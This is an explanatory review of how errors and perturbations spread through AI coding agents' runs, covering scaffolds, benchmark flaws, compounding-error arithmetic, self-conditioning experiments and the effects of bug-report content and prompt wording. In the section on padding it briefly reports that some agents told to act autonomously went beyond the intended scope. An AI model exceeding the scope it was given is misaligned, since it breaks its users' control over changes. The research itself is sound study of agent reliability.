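# How early errors spread through the work of AI coding agents

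## How coding agents work and how a disturbance enters a run

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, such as reading a file or running a test, and seeing the result. Developers give these agents bug reports and feature requests, and often check only the finished code. A single attempt can take dozens of steps, and at each one the model works from the text that earlier steps produced. An early mistake, whether the agent makes it or picks it up from a bug report, can therefore affect every later step. It can also have no lasting effect if the agent finds contrary evidence and changes course.

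### The agent's loop

A language model only turns text into more text. The program around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" or "framework" in some papers), gives the model tools, carries out its actions and manages its input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model responds with a message to the user instead.

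The context is the text the model receives as input when it generates its next action. A step is one turn of the loop (some reasoning, one action and the result), and a trajectory is the full record of steps. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, so the old prompt forms the beginning of the new one. Early errors persist because a wrong guess from step 3 is still part of the input at step 30, next to file contents and test results. The prompt labels each item with who wrote it but doesn't mark whether it was true.

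### One bug, two reports

Most repairs pass through the same stages: reading the issue, finding the code, diagnosing the cause, editing, testing and submitting. Scaffolds partly prescribe these stages. According to *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), the instructions in SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold, tell the model to explore the code, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, rerun the script and think about edge cases. Agents also return to editing or diagnosis after a test fails.

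An invented bug shows how a false start affects this sequence. A hotel's booking program charges guests who stay from noon on 24 October to noon on 26 October for three nights instead of two. The clocks go back during the stay, so it lasts 49 hours, and the function `count_nights` in `dates.py` divides the hours by 24 and rounds up. `invoice.py` multiplies the result by the room price, and `calendar.py` uses it to show which rooms are occupied. Two users report the overcharge; one suspects `count_nights` and the other suspects `invoice.py`.

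| Stage | Run with the correct report | Run with the wrong report | What could still put the second run right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent suspects `count_nights` | The agent suspects `invoice.py` | Treating the user's suspicion as a guess |
| Finding the code | It opens `dates.py` | It opens `invoice.py` and finds nights multiplied by price | Looking up where the number of nights comes from |
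| Diagnosing | It sees 49 hours round up to three nights | It decides that invoices need a correction when the clocks change | Printing the answer of `count_nights` before the invoice uses it |
| Editing | It makes `count_nights` compare calendar dates | It makes `invoice.py` subtract a night from such stays | Asking why a billing file needs a rule about clocks |
| Testing | The invoice and the calendar both show two nights | The invoice shows two nights, and the agent stops there | Checking the calendar, which still shows three |
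| Submitting | The project's hidden tests pass | A hidden test of `count_nights` fails | Nothing inside the run |

Most of these corrections would take the agent one command. They take more work after the edit, because the agent then has to remove code as well as give up its diagnosis. The test is a weak safeguard because the agent wrote it to match that diagnosis. If the agent misses every chance to correct the error, the run has reached lock-in, the step after which a failed run shows no successful recovery.

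Coding agents can repair the wrong part of a program even without a misleading report. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. They found twelve tasks that no agent solved, although the correct fix changed at most ten lines in a single file. The best agents found the right file in all twelve tasks and edited it in ten. They mostly repaired the wrong layer of the program, for example the function that showed the symptom instead of the one that caused it, and their fixes passed the agents' own tests.

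### Where a perturbation can enter

A perturbation is a deliberate or accidental change to what the agent receives. In the hotel example, it came in through the request. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts perturbations by the input they alter and by whether they remove information, add irrelevant information or add false information. Its examples for a coding task are an issue without its stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash), history from an unrelated login bug, and a tool description that does not match the tool.

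A disturbance can also enter through the repository. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) describes code changes that mislead agents without changing the program's behavior. In one case, a Claude Opus model searched for a keyword from the issue and found unused strings containing it. Files can change during a run as well. The benchmark *SWE-Touch* (2026) inserts conflicting edits partway through and tells the agent that the user made them.

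Tool results are a third source of disturbance. A search may cut off its list of matches, or a test may fail only because a package is missing. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that returns a failed command to the model as an ordinary result, so that the model can react. Spurious failures reach the model the same way.

When a conversation outgrows the model's limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that summarizes earlier work. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, summaries in Claude Code keep the user's requests and key pieces of code but can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Claude Code also saves notes for itself and loads the first part of them at the start of each new session, so a wrong note can outlast the task that produced it.

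Which input is corrupted seems to matter more than how it is corrupted. When Xu and colleagues altered the same input in different ways, the sets of tasks that suffered were more alike than when they altered different inputs in the same way. They tested office work and general tool use, not repository repair, so this pattern may not carry over to code. Their finding about tools probably does. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate of the model Hunyuan-3-High by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a tool with a false description still runs and raises no error. Each figure comes from only 19 altered tasks.

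### Noise, honest mistakes and hostile input

Noise includes typing errors, irrelevant log lines and odd variable names. It makes no false claim about the task, but it does harm by hiding or diluting what matters. An honest mistake is a false claim from someone who wants the task to succeed, like the user who suspected `invoice.py`. Hostile input comes from someone who wants the agent to do something its user would refuse. The same sentence could be a mistake or an attack, but the two call for different measurements. An average over typical cases is informative for noise and honest mistakes because they occur at some natural frequency. It is a poor guide to the danger of attacks because an attacker looks for the wording that works and repeats it.

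An agent can receive a bad input without making an error itself. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies actions that contradict the agent's instructions, its own history or what it has just observed. It covers situations that arise in ordinary use and excludes adversarial ones. By its definition, an agent that reads a correct file and misreports the contents has made its own error. An agent that opens `invoice.py` because the user named it is still faithful to its input, even though that input is false. It becomes unfaithful if it sees `count_nights` return three and still blames the invoice.

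### Three carriers of an error

An error in a run can persist in the agent's stated belief, in the text of its context and in the files it has changed. Correcting it in one place does not correct it in the others. Suppose the agent in the second run identifies `count_nights` as the source of the bug and repairs it, but does not undo its earlier edit to `invoice.py`. The agent's belief is now correct, but `invoice.py` still subtracts one from the two nights the function returns, so the guest is charged for only one.

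The reverse happens when someone restores the files but keeps the conversation. Anthropic notes that switching to another branch (a parallel version of the project) in Claude Code changes the files the agent sees but not its conversation history, so the agent can still read the old diagnosis. The agent's saved checkpoints can undo changes to files but not to a database or a deployed service.

An agent's claim can also stay in the context after the evidence for it has been removed. One method that Fan and colleagues tested replaces old tool results with short stubs when the context fills up. If an incomplete search had led the agent to write that only `invoice.py` uses the number of nights, the stub would replace the search result, but the agent's sentence would remain. Their scaffold also keeps the original task description word for word throughout the run, so a wrong bug report would remain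 after the file contents that contradicted it had been removed.

### How benchmarks set and score tasks

Most experiments on these questions use tasks from three benchmarks. The usual score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose final code passes the benchmark's tests.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python repositories. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a solution counts as correct only if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

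*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two groups of tests on larger changes. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories, some of which contain startups' private code. The reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. People rewrote the issues and added lists of requirements so that agents would not fail because they lacked information.

Terminal-Bench covers work on the command line, such as compiling code, configuring systems and training models. Each of its 89 tasks comes with a written instruction, an isolated container, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The tests check the final state of the system, and in the version that *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) used, every condition had to hold for a task to count as solved.

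The first two benchmarks have serious faults. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not solve reliably, and found material problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that leading models could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Broken tasks and memorized fixes can both hide the effect of a perturbation. A task with an impossible test fails whether or not the run is perturbed, and a model that has memorized the fix may ignore a misleading report that would have caused an error on new code. Some of the twelve tasks that all 19 agents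 failed may also have bad tests.

### Why a single pair of runs proves little

Two runs from identical input can diverge within a few words. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and usually picks it at random from a set of likely candidates. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the model pick the most likely token every time, but small differences in rounding and in how servers group requests can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also identifies causes outside the model: tools fail, databases change and providers update their systems.

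In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary when nothing changes between runs. They tested three open-weight models from 2025 in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on all of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trajectories. The resolve rate of a given setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Results on single tasks were far less stable than these totals. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five, so it both succeeded and failed on 37.4% of tasks.

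In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file and put its edit in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference cascading into opposite outcomes, which is plausible, but two runs are not enough to establish that the wording was responsible. Testing this would require restoring the run at that token and continuing it many times with each wording. Not every difference changes the outcome. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the code per experiment, and all of them were correct.

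If an agent solves a task half the time and a perturbation has no effect, the clean run will still succeed and the perturbed run fail in 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5) by chance. Xu and colleagues ran each version of a task once per model and attributed any difference within a pair to the perturbation. Their averages over hundreds of runs can support that conclusion, but a single pair cannot. They also compared each clean run with twelve perturbed ones, so one lucky clean success inflates the apparent harm in all twelve comparisons.

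A sound measurement requires running the same agent several times on each task with the perturbation and several times without it, as a control, and comparing the two resolve rates. Everything else has to match, including the state of the repository and any outside service. If the perturbation adds a paragraph with a false claim to the bug report, the control should contain a harmless paragraph of similar length, so that the effect of the claim can be separated from the effect of a longer text. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the same logic to single pieces of generated code, with ten samples from each original prompt and ten from each altered one. At the typical spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about two full passes through the benchmark per condition, while two points takes nine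 and one point takes 36.

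## The arithmetic of compounding and correction

Whether a long run succeeds despite errors depends on how often the agent makes and corrects them. A simple model with three probabilities can represent both. The values used here are illustrative and were not measured on any coding agent.

### Errors without correction

Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, independently of the other steps, and never corrects anything. A run of n steps then succeeds only if every step is right, which has probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If the agent gets 95% of its steps right (e = 0.05), a 40-step run succeeds with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

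The same formula gives the number of steps an agent can take before its success rate drops to a chosen level s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the horizon length. If p is the accuracy per step, the horizon is ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, it is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. People usually cite this arithmetic as a warning about long tasks. Sinha and colleagues point out that it also means that, once accuracy is high, a gain that hardly registers on a short test can multiply the length of task a model can finish.

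The paper presents the formula as an illustration and states its two assumptions, that accuracy is constant and independent across steps and that the model never corrects itself. The second assumption is false for coding agents, which often go back to diagnosing the problem after a test fails.

### Adding correction

Now suppose that an error can stay open after it occurs. At each later step, the agent fixes it with probability r, it locks in with probability l, or it stays open with probability 1 − r − l. The probability that it eventually locks in is l + (1 − r − l)l + (1 − r − l)²l + … = l/(r + l). With r = 0.4 and l = 0.1, one error in five locks in. The chance that a step introduces an error that eventually locks in therefore falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the success rate over 40 steps rises from 13% to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%.

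This approximation lets a new error start at every step, even while the agent is still dealing with an old one, and ignores errors still open when the run ends. Tracking the run step by step, with at most one open error at a time, gives a 64% chance that the agent finishes with no error, a 6% chance that an error is still open and a 30% chance that one has locked in.

Better correction can help about as much as better accuracy. Doubling r to 0.8 raises the approximate success rate to 80%, and halving e raises it to 82%. In a real run, though, r and l would change from step to step. In the hotel example, r would be lower after the edit to `invoice.py` than before it.

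### Whether one error makes the next more likely

Both versions of the model assume that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a new one. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that involves no coding. The language model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. Because the prompt supplies the plan and the knowledge, the task isolates what they call execution, which means carrying out steps already decided on.

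They first ran Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers also scored each turn separately, marking it correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This score also fell during a run, so carrying wrong totals forward did not fully explain the decline.

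Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, set the share that was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After an entirely correct history, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. This is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. The evidence is causal because the experimenters planted the errors themselves and used the correct history as the control.

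Larger models were more accurate over long tasks but were still prone to self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the share of errors in that history increased.

Thinking did remove self-conditioning in Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may lead a model to focus on solving the task rather than continuing the pattern in its context. Another possible reason is that the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn began without it. Prompting ordinary Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

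Self-verification helped less. The researchers told models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Gemma3 12B lasted longer when it received only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it received, the better it did. Part of that gain may come from having less text to process. Dropping older turns also suits this task unusually well, because the last total contains everything the model needs from them. A coding agent that kept only its last few steps would lose the request and the files it had read.

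The encouraging result for thinking models may not carry over fully to coding. The models did not refer back to their earlier totals when reasoning, and they could ignore those totals because the words needed to recompute the sum were still in the context. A coding agent cannot ignore its earlier work in the same way, because it goes on to read and run the files it has edited.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs, again outside coding. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These rough estimates come from reading notes on each failure. An agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, and the analysis had no control condition to rule that out.

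### Errors that persist without multiplying

An error can ruin a run without making new errors more likely. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a bookkeeping task of numbering each record as it arrived. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one number in the model's own history by ten, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. It added one correctly each time, so scoring each step separately would have shown no problem.

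In another 20 runs, the model received an exact reminder of the true count before every later message, and it returned to the right number within two steps every time. In the correction formula, r was zero when the model had only its own history and close to one when it had reliable outside evidence. A failing test can also give a coding agent outside evidence, but it usually shows only that something is wrong, whereas Serval's reminder contained the answer. Because Serval repeated the reminder at every step, the experiment does not show whether one reminder would have been enough.

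### Why clustered errors prove little

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) counts errors in ordinary reasoning on tasks where a model must keep track of an exact state, mostly artificial puzzles such as reordering a list by swapping neighbors. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. The paper's table of these rates doesn't show which model or task they came from.

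They interpret the threefold difference as a sign that errors propagate. It fits that explanation, but it would also appear if some tasks were harder than others. Suppose that 80% of tasks have an error rate of 1% per step, the other 20% have a rate of 12%, and no error affects the next step. A step that follows an error probably belongs to a hard task, so its error rate is about 9%. After a correct step, the rate is about 3%. These rates almost exactly match the measured ones.

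Steps can also get harder within a task. Guo and colleagues themselves find that errors become more common deeper into a chain of reasoning, which would make them cluster late in a run. In Serval's bookkeeping task, the model also had to recognize records it had seen before, and its error rate at this rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Some of the rise came from records last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which by design could appear only late in the run. For records seen 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first.

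The chance of a flawless run depends only on the error rate after correct steps, because no step in such a run follows an error. It would be the same even if errors really did depend on one another. At 3.1% per step, the chance is about 28% over 40 steps. Self-conditioning matters for runs that need to recover, because the agent is more likely to make a new mistake while repairing an old one. The correction formula leaves this out, so it is too optimistic for agents with strong self-conditioning.

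### Whether early errors do the most harm

An early error plausibly does more damage than a late one, because more of the work depends on it. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, using experiments on competition mathematics. They took a model's correct solution, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and put the remaining text at the start of a new attempt as if it were the model's first step. In one version, they also changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively", a cue to try another approach. With the changed number, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

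This shows that models can adopt a wrong number placed in their own reasoning. It is weaker evidence about early errors, because the inserted "first step" was an almost complete solution with a wrong result, and the researchers did not try the same change at a later point. Their second test used real false starts, in which a model had reasoned its way to a wrong answer before considering an alternative, and the harm was much smaller. Most of the eight models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. The test had only 53 questions, so a loss of 3.7 points is about two questions. Liao and colleagues had also discarded any false start that either of two smaller models could recover from, so the remaining ones should have been harder to recover from than usual.

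Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, reached the opposite conclusion with school mathematics. They changed one number in a correct solution and let Qwen2.5-7B continue from there. In four-step solutions, an error in step 2 lowered accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, one in step 3 by 29.6 and one in step 4 by 51.7. They attribute this to a growing commitment to the line of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the number in the last step is usually the answer, so no further calculation can expose the mistake. Their appendix, however, reports losses of about 60 points for wrong numbers at all three positions, and they do not explain the conflict. The other type of error they tested, a reversed operation such as minus for plus, did more damage in later steps in both sets of results.

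In a larger experiment, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026, *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*) turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier results. They ran eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, with and without a perturbation. For seven kinds of perturbation, they compared early, middle and late positions. The table gives the average loss in task success across the eight models, in percentage points.

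| Perturbation | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific terms replaced | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Units or scales changed | 3.7 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Symbols changed or reused | 5.6 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Necessary condition left out | 22.4 | 18.2 | 24.5 |
| Statement that contradicts earlier results | 44.4 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| Correlation presented as a cause | 41.3 | 85.9 | 77.4 |
| Unsuitable method suggested | 30.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

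Late perturbations did more harm than early ones in all seven rows, though some of the gaps are small, and in two rows perturbations in the middle did the most harm. Results also varied between models, which the averages don't show. When someone suggested an unsuitable method, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 43 points if the suggestion came early and 75 if it came late, while Claude Opus 5 lost 23 early and 16 late. The type of perturbation mattered much more than its timing. Replacing terms late in the task did less than a quarter as much harm as a false causal claim made early.

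Lyu and colleagues suggest that late perturbations leave less opportunity to check and recover. The correction formula gives the same result. With r = 0.4 and l = 0.1, the agent eventually fixes 80% of errors given enough steps. It fixes 70% with three steps left, 40% with one, and none with zero. If r and l stay constant, an early error is always at least as likely to be fixed as a late one.

Early errors can still do more harm if they lead to further errors that each need a separate fix. A wrong diagnosis in a coding run may lead to a wrong edit, a test that confirms the edit and a misleading note. If the agent has an independent 80% chance of fixing each of these four errors, it fixes all of them in only 41% of runs, about the same as for a single error with one step left. Whether an early error does more harm than a late one therefore depends on whether the agent gets chances to correct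 it faster than it adds work that relies on it.

The three experiments differ in how much room they leave for correction and for further errors. A four-step solution leaves little room for either. The scientific agents followed a fixed series of subtasks, so they could not choose to redo one. Of the effects that spread past the turn where they first appeared, only 17.1% disappeared before the end. The larger model that withstood false starts in competition mathematics could reason freely and at length, which gave it time to reconsider.

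Coding agents can usually rerun a program or reread a file, which should help them correct early errors, but their edits also accumulate, which can compound those errors. None of the three experiments involved repairing a repository, so they do not establish which effect is stronger in that kind of work.

### What success on whole tasks can reveal

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert takes to do it, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. By 2025 this length was doubling about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues note that, under the simple formula, such growth requires only smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step. For an agent to go from completing 100 steps half the time to completing 400 half the time, its accuracy per step must rise from 99.3% to 99.8%.

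In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's data fit a constant hazard, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, so each agent has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of 19-minute tasks. Ord saw the good fit as a hint that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other sets of tasks.

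The constant-hazard model is useful for predicting success on similar tasks of a different length, but it does not describe what happens inside a run. Each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks, and a minute of human work may take an agent one step or twenty. Serval also observes that a success curve falls whether the error rate per step is constant or rising.

The way accuracy falls with task length can be evidence against a constant error rate, but it does not identify the cause. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on their puzzles fell faster with length than a constant error rate allows. They fitted an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, so accuracy falls to 50% at about 22 steps, instead of 35 with a constant 2% rate. They acknowledge that they inferred these rates from overall accuracy rather than measuring them at each step.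 A mixture of easy and hard tasks has the opposite effect. Accuracy falls more slowly as length increases, because the long tasks that an agent still completes are mostly easy ones. The two effects can cancel out and produce a curve that looks like a constant error rate.

Such a curve also doesn't show how often an agent corrects its errors. Suppose one agent makes an error in 5% of its steps and a fifth of those errors lock in, while another errs in only 1% of its steps but never corrects anything. The approximation gives both a loss of 1% per step, so they have the same success rate at every length, 67% at 40 steps. But if a misleading bug report caused one error at the start, the first agent would still succeed in about 54% of runs, and the second would always fail.

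## Noise in the request and harmless changes to the code

Many disturbances to an agent's input contain no false claim. A request can be a long report or a single line, and two programmers can write the same function in quite different styles. In experiments, tone, padding and code style have small effects on average, while leaving out information does far more damage.

### Short and casual requests

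Benchmark issues are longer and tidier than what people type to an agent. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, measured the difference using SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They kept the first request of each session and discarded text that a tool or another model had written, which left 718 requests. In 88% of these, the user gave only the problem and, at most, miscellaneous context such as a link. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro were that bare. Among requests to fix a bug, 5% described the behavior the user wanted, compared with 74% of the benchmark bug reports. In tone, 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark issues were formal.

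The researchers then turned benchmark issues into realistic requests. GPT-5.4 first sorted the sentences of each issue into categories without rewriting them. The categories for bugs were the observed problem, the desired behavior, the steps to reproduce the problem, the environment (such as software versions) and anything else. The categories for new features were the request, its motivation and anything else. GPT-5.4 then rephrased the text as casual instructions, keeping code, error messages and file paths intact. This produced 381 tasks, about half of them bugs, in which the researchers could vary style and content separately.

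In the main test, each request contained only the problem, sometimes with miscellaneous context, in the proportions found in SWE-chat. Seven models attempted both versions of every task three times in the same simple scaffold. All seven did worse on the realistic version, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro's resolve rate fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 points for new features.

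Missing information accounts for nearly all of the loss on bug fixes. In separate tests with four of the models, casual rewording alone changed the average resolve rate by 0.0 points. Removing the miscellaneous context, the environment and the reproduction steps lowered the rate by 1.8 points, and removing the desired behavior lowered it by another 8.0. The result for new features is less clear. Rewording lowered the average rate by 1.8 points and removing the motivation lowered it by 3.4, but the drop from rewording was not statistically significant for any model, and the drop from removing the motivation was significant for only one.

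In the hotel example, a user might write only that the October invoice is wrong. The agent then has to decide what the right invoice would be. The agents in these experiments could not ask the user, and they did little extra investigation. Six of the seven models took more steps on realistic requests, but those six averaged only 1.8% more. When a requirement is unstated, the agent seems to make an assumption about it early in the run, and later steps build on that assumption.

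Part of the loss may come from the tests. The requirement lists in SWE-bench Pro specify what the hidden tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged them into the issue before sorting it. Without these lists, an agent can write a fix that the user would accept and still fail a test of a detail nobody mentioned. The researchers left out the strongest models available at the time, which might be better at guessing such details.

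### Which parts of a bug report matter

RealSWE had no categories for proposed fixes or suspected bug locations, but Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) examined both in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*. They labeled 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified by hand and ran three models on each report three times. After controlling for the length of the report, the size of the correct fix and the estimated difficulty, the odds of success were about four times as high when the report contained a fix in code, and three times as high when it described one in words.

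Bugs whose reports suggest a fix might still be easier to solve. To test this, the researchers took 65 reports that contained every kind of information and removed some of it. The table gives the resulting odds of success relative to the odds with the complete report. The last column converts these into a success rate for a bug that the agent would fix half the time with the complete report.

| Information removed | Odds ratio | Success rate, down from 50% |
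|---|---|---|
| Reproduction steps and expected behavior | 0.82 | 45% |
| Location of the bug | 0.78 | 44% |
| Suggested fix | 0.65 | 39% |
| Location and suggested fix | 0.42 | 30% |
| All of the above | 0.38 | 28% |

The first two effects were not statistically significant. Suggested fixes helped mainly when they described the complete solution, as 68 of the 114 in the full set did. Removing a complete suggestion lowered success by 11%, and removing a partial one made no difference. Agents given neither the location nor the suggested fix took 7% to 23% more steps, depending on the model, so they did search more in this case.

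The two studies disagree about how much desired behavior matters. Kim and colleagues found it to be the most valuable item, but Bruno and colleagues found no clear effect from removing it together with the reproduction steps. Their odds ratio barely changed even when the location and the suggested fix were already gone. Different definitions may explain some of this. One scheme counts "`count_nights` should compare calendar dates" as a suggested fix, but the other has no such category and might class it as desired behavior. Only one of the studies includes the requirement lists of SWE-bench Pro. With 65 reports, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

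Neither study found a clear benefit from reproduction steps, which developers rate among the most useful parts of a bug report. Agents can often write their own script to reproduce a bug, but they have no comparable way to find out what a user intended.

### Padding and instructions about how to work

Longer prompts do not necessarily distract an agent. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) varied the wording of 24 small coding tasks over 4,644 runs, using six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5 in two scaffolds, Pi and Claude Code. The main measure was the number of reasoning tokens compared with a plain prompt that stated the goal, scope, success criteria and test command.

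| Change to the prompt | Effect on the task | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The same requirements, stated again | None | about 1.0× |
| A paragraph about an unrelated company debate | None | 1.03× |
| Develop several approaches and compare them | Same goal, more work | 2.4–7.4× |
| Think very deeply and verify every step | Same goal, more work | 1.6–2.2× |
| Be absolutely certain and keep rechecking | Same goal, more work | 1.3–1.9× |
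| Name only the area of the problem | Goal left vague | 1.44× |

Text that didn't change the task had almost no effect on the agents. Instructions about how to work changed what the agents did, even though the goal stayed the same. When asked for several approaches, agents considered and dropped a median of about three, but they didn't make more edits. When asked to be certain, they made a median of 1.75 extra tool calls after the tests had passed, and one agent reran a passing test suite six times.

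None of this extra work measurably improved the results. Agents asked for several approaches succeeded in 95.2% of runs, compared with 96.5% for agents given the plain prompt. But the tasks were too easy to show much benefit, since each involved fewer than four files and agents nearly always solved them anyway.

The vague request had the lowest success rate of any variant, 83%. It asked the agent to "improve the situation" in price and discount calculations, without naming the bug, the success criteria or the tests. Leaving these out changes the task itself, so the result belongs with those on missing information. An invitation to tidy nearby code also partly changes the task. Weinberger and Hozez class it as preserving the task, but it permits more changes. In 5% to 8% of runs with this instruction or a similar one to act autonomously, the agent went outside the intended scope.

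These effects depended on the scaffold. On matched tasks, instructions to explore the repository multiplied reasoning by 1.1 to 2.4 in Pi and by 4 to 4.8 in Claude Code. The scaffold could also explain much of why runs with the most redundant checking cost 18 times as much as runs with none. That comparison pools both scaffolds, and Claude Code devoted a larger share of its tool calls to tests than Pi did and cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task.

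An otherwise harmless instruction can also cause failures when the request is unclear. Telling agents to make the smallest sufficient change and stop once the criteria were met did no damage on well-specified tasks. On one ambiguous task, however, agents given this instruction failed in three of five runs because they did not open a requirements file in the repository. With the plain prompt, they failed in none of five. This is a small sample, but it is plausible that the instruction discouraged agents from looking for the missing requirements.

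### Rewriting code without changing its behavior

The code an agent reads can also vary in harmless ways. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* tests 14 rewrites that leave a program's behavior unchanged. Some resemble routine tidying, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of a condition. Others are deliberately odd, such as adding a double negation, a block that can never run, or an unused method named after a term in the issue. Each altered copy of a repository combined three rewrites chosen at random, and the researchers confirmed that the task's tests gave the same results as before.

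They ran four models in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Every agent attempted each task 20 times with the original code and once on each of 20 altered copies. The resolve rate was lower on the altered copies in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The drop was statistically significant in six combinations, and chance alone would produce fewer than one significant drop.

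| Average loss across four models, in percentage points | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| OpenCode | 1.65 | 3.65 |

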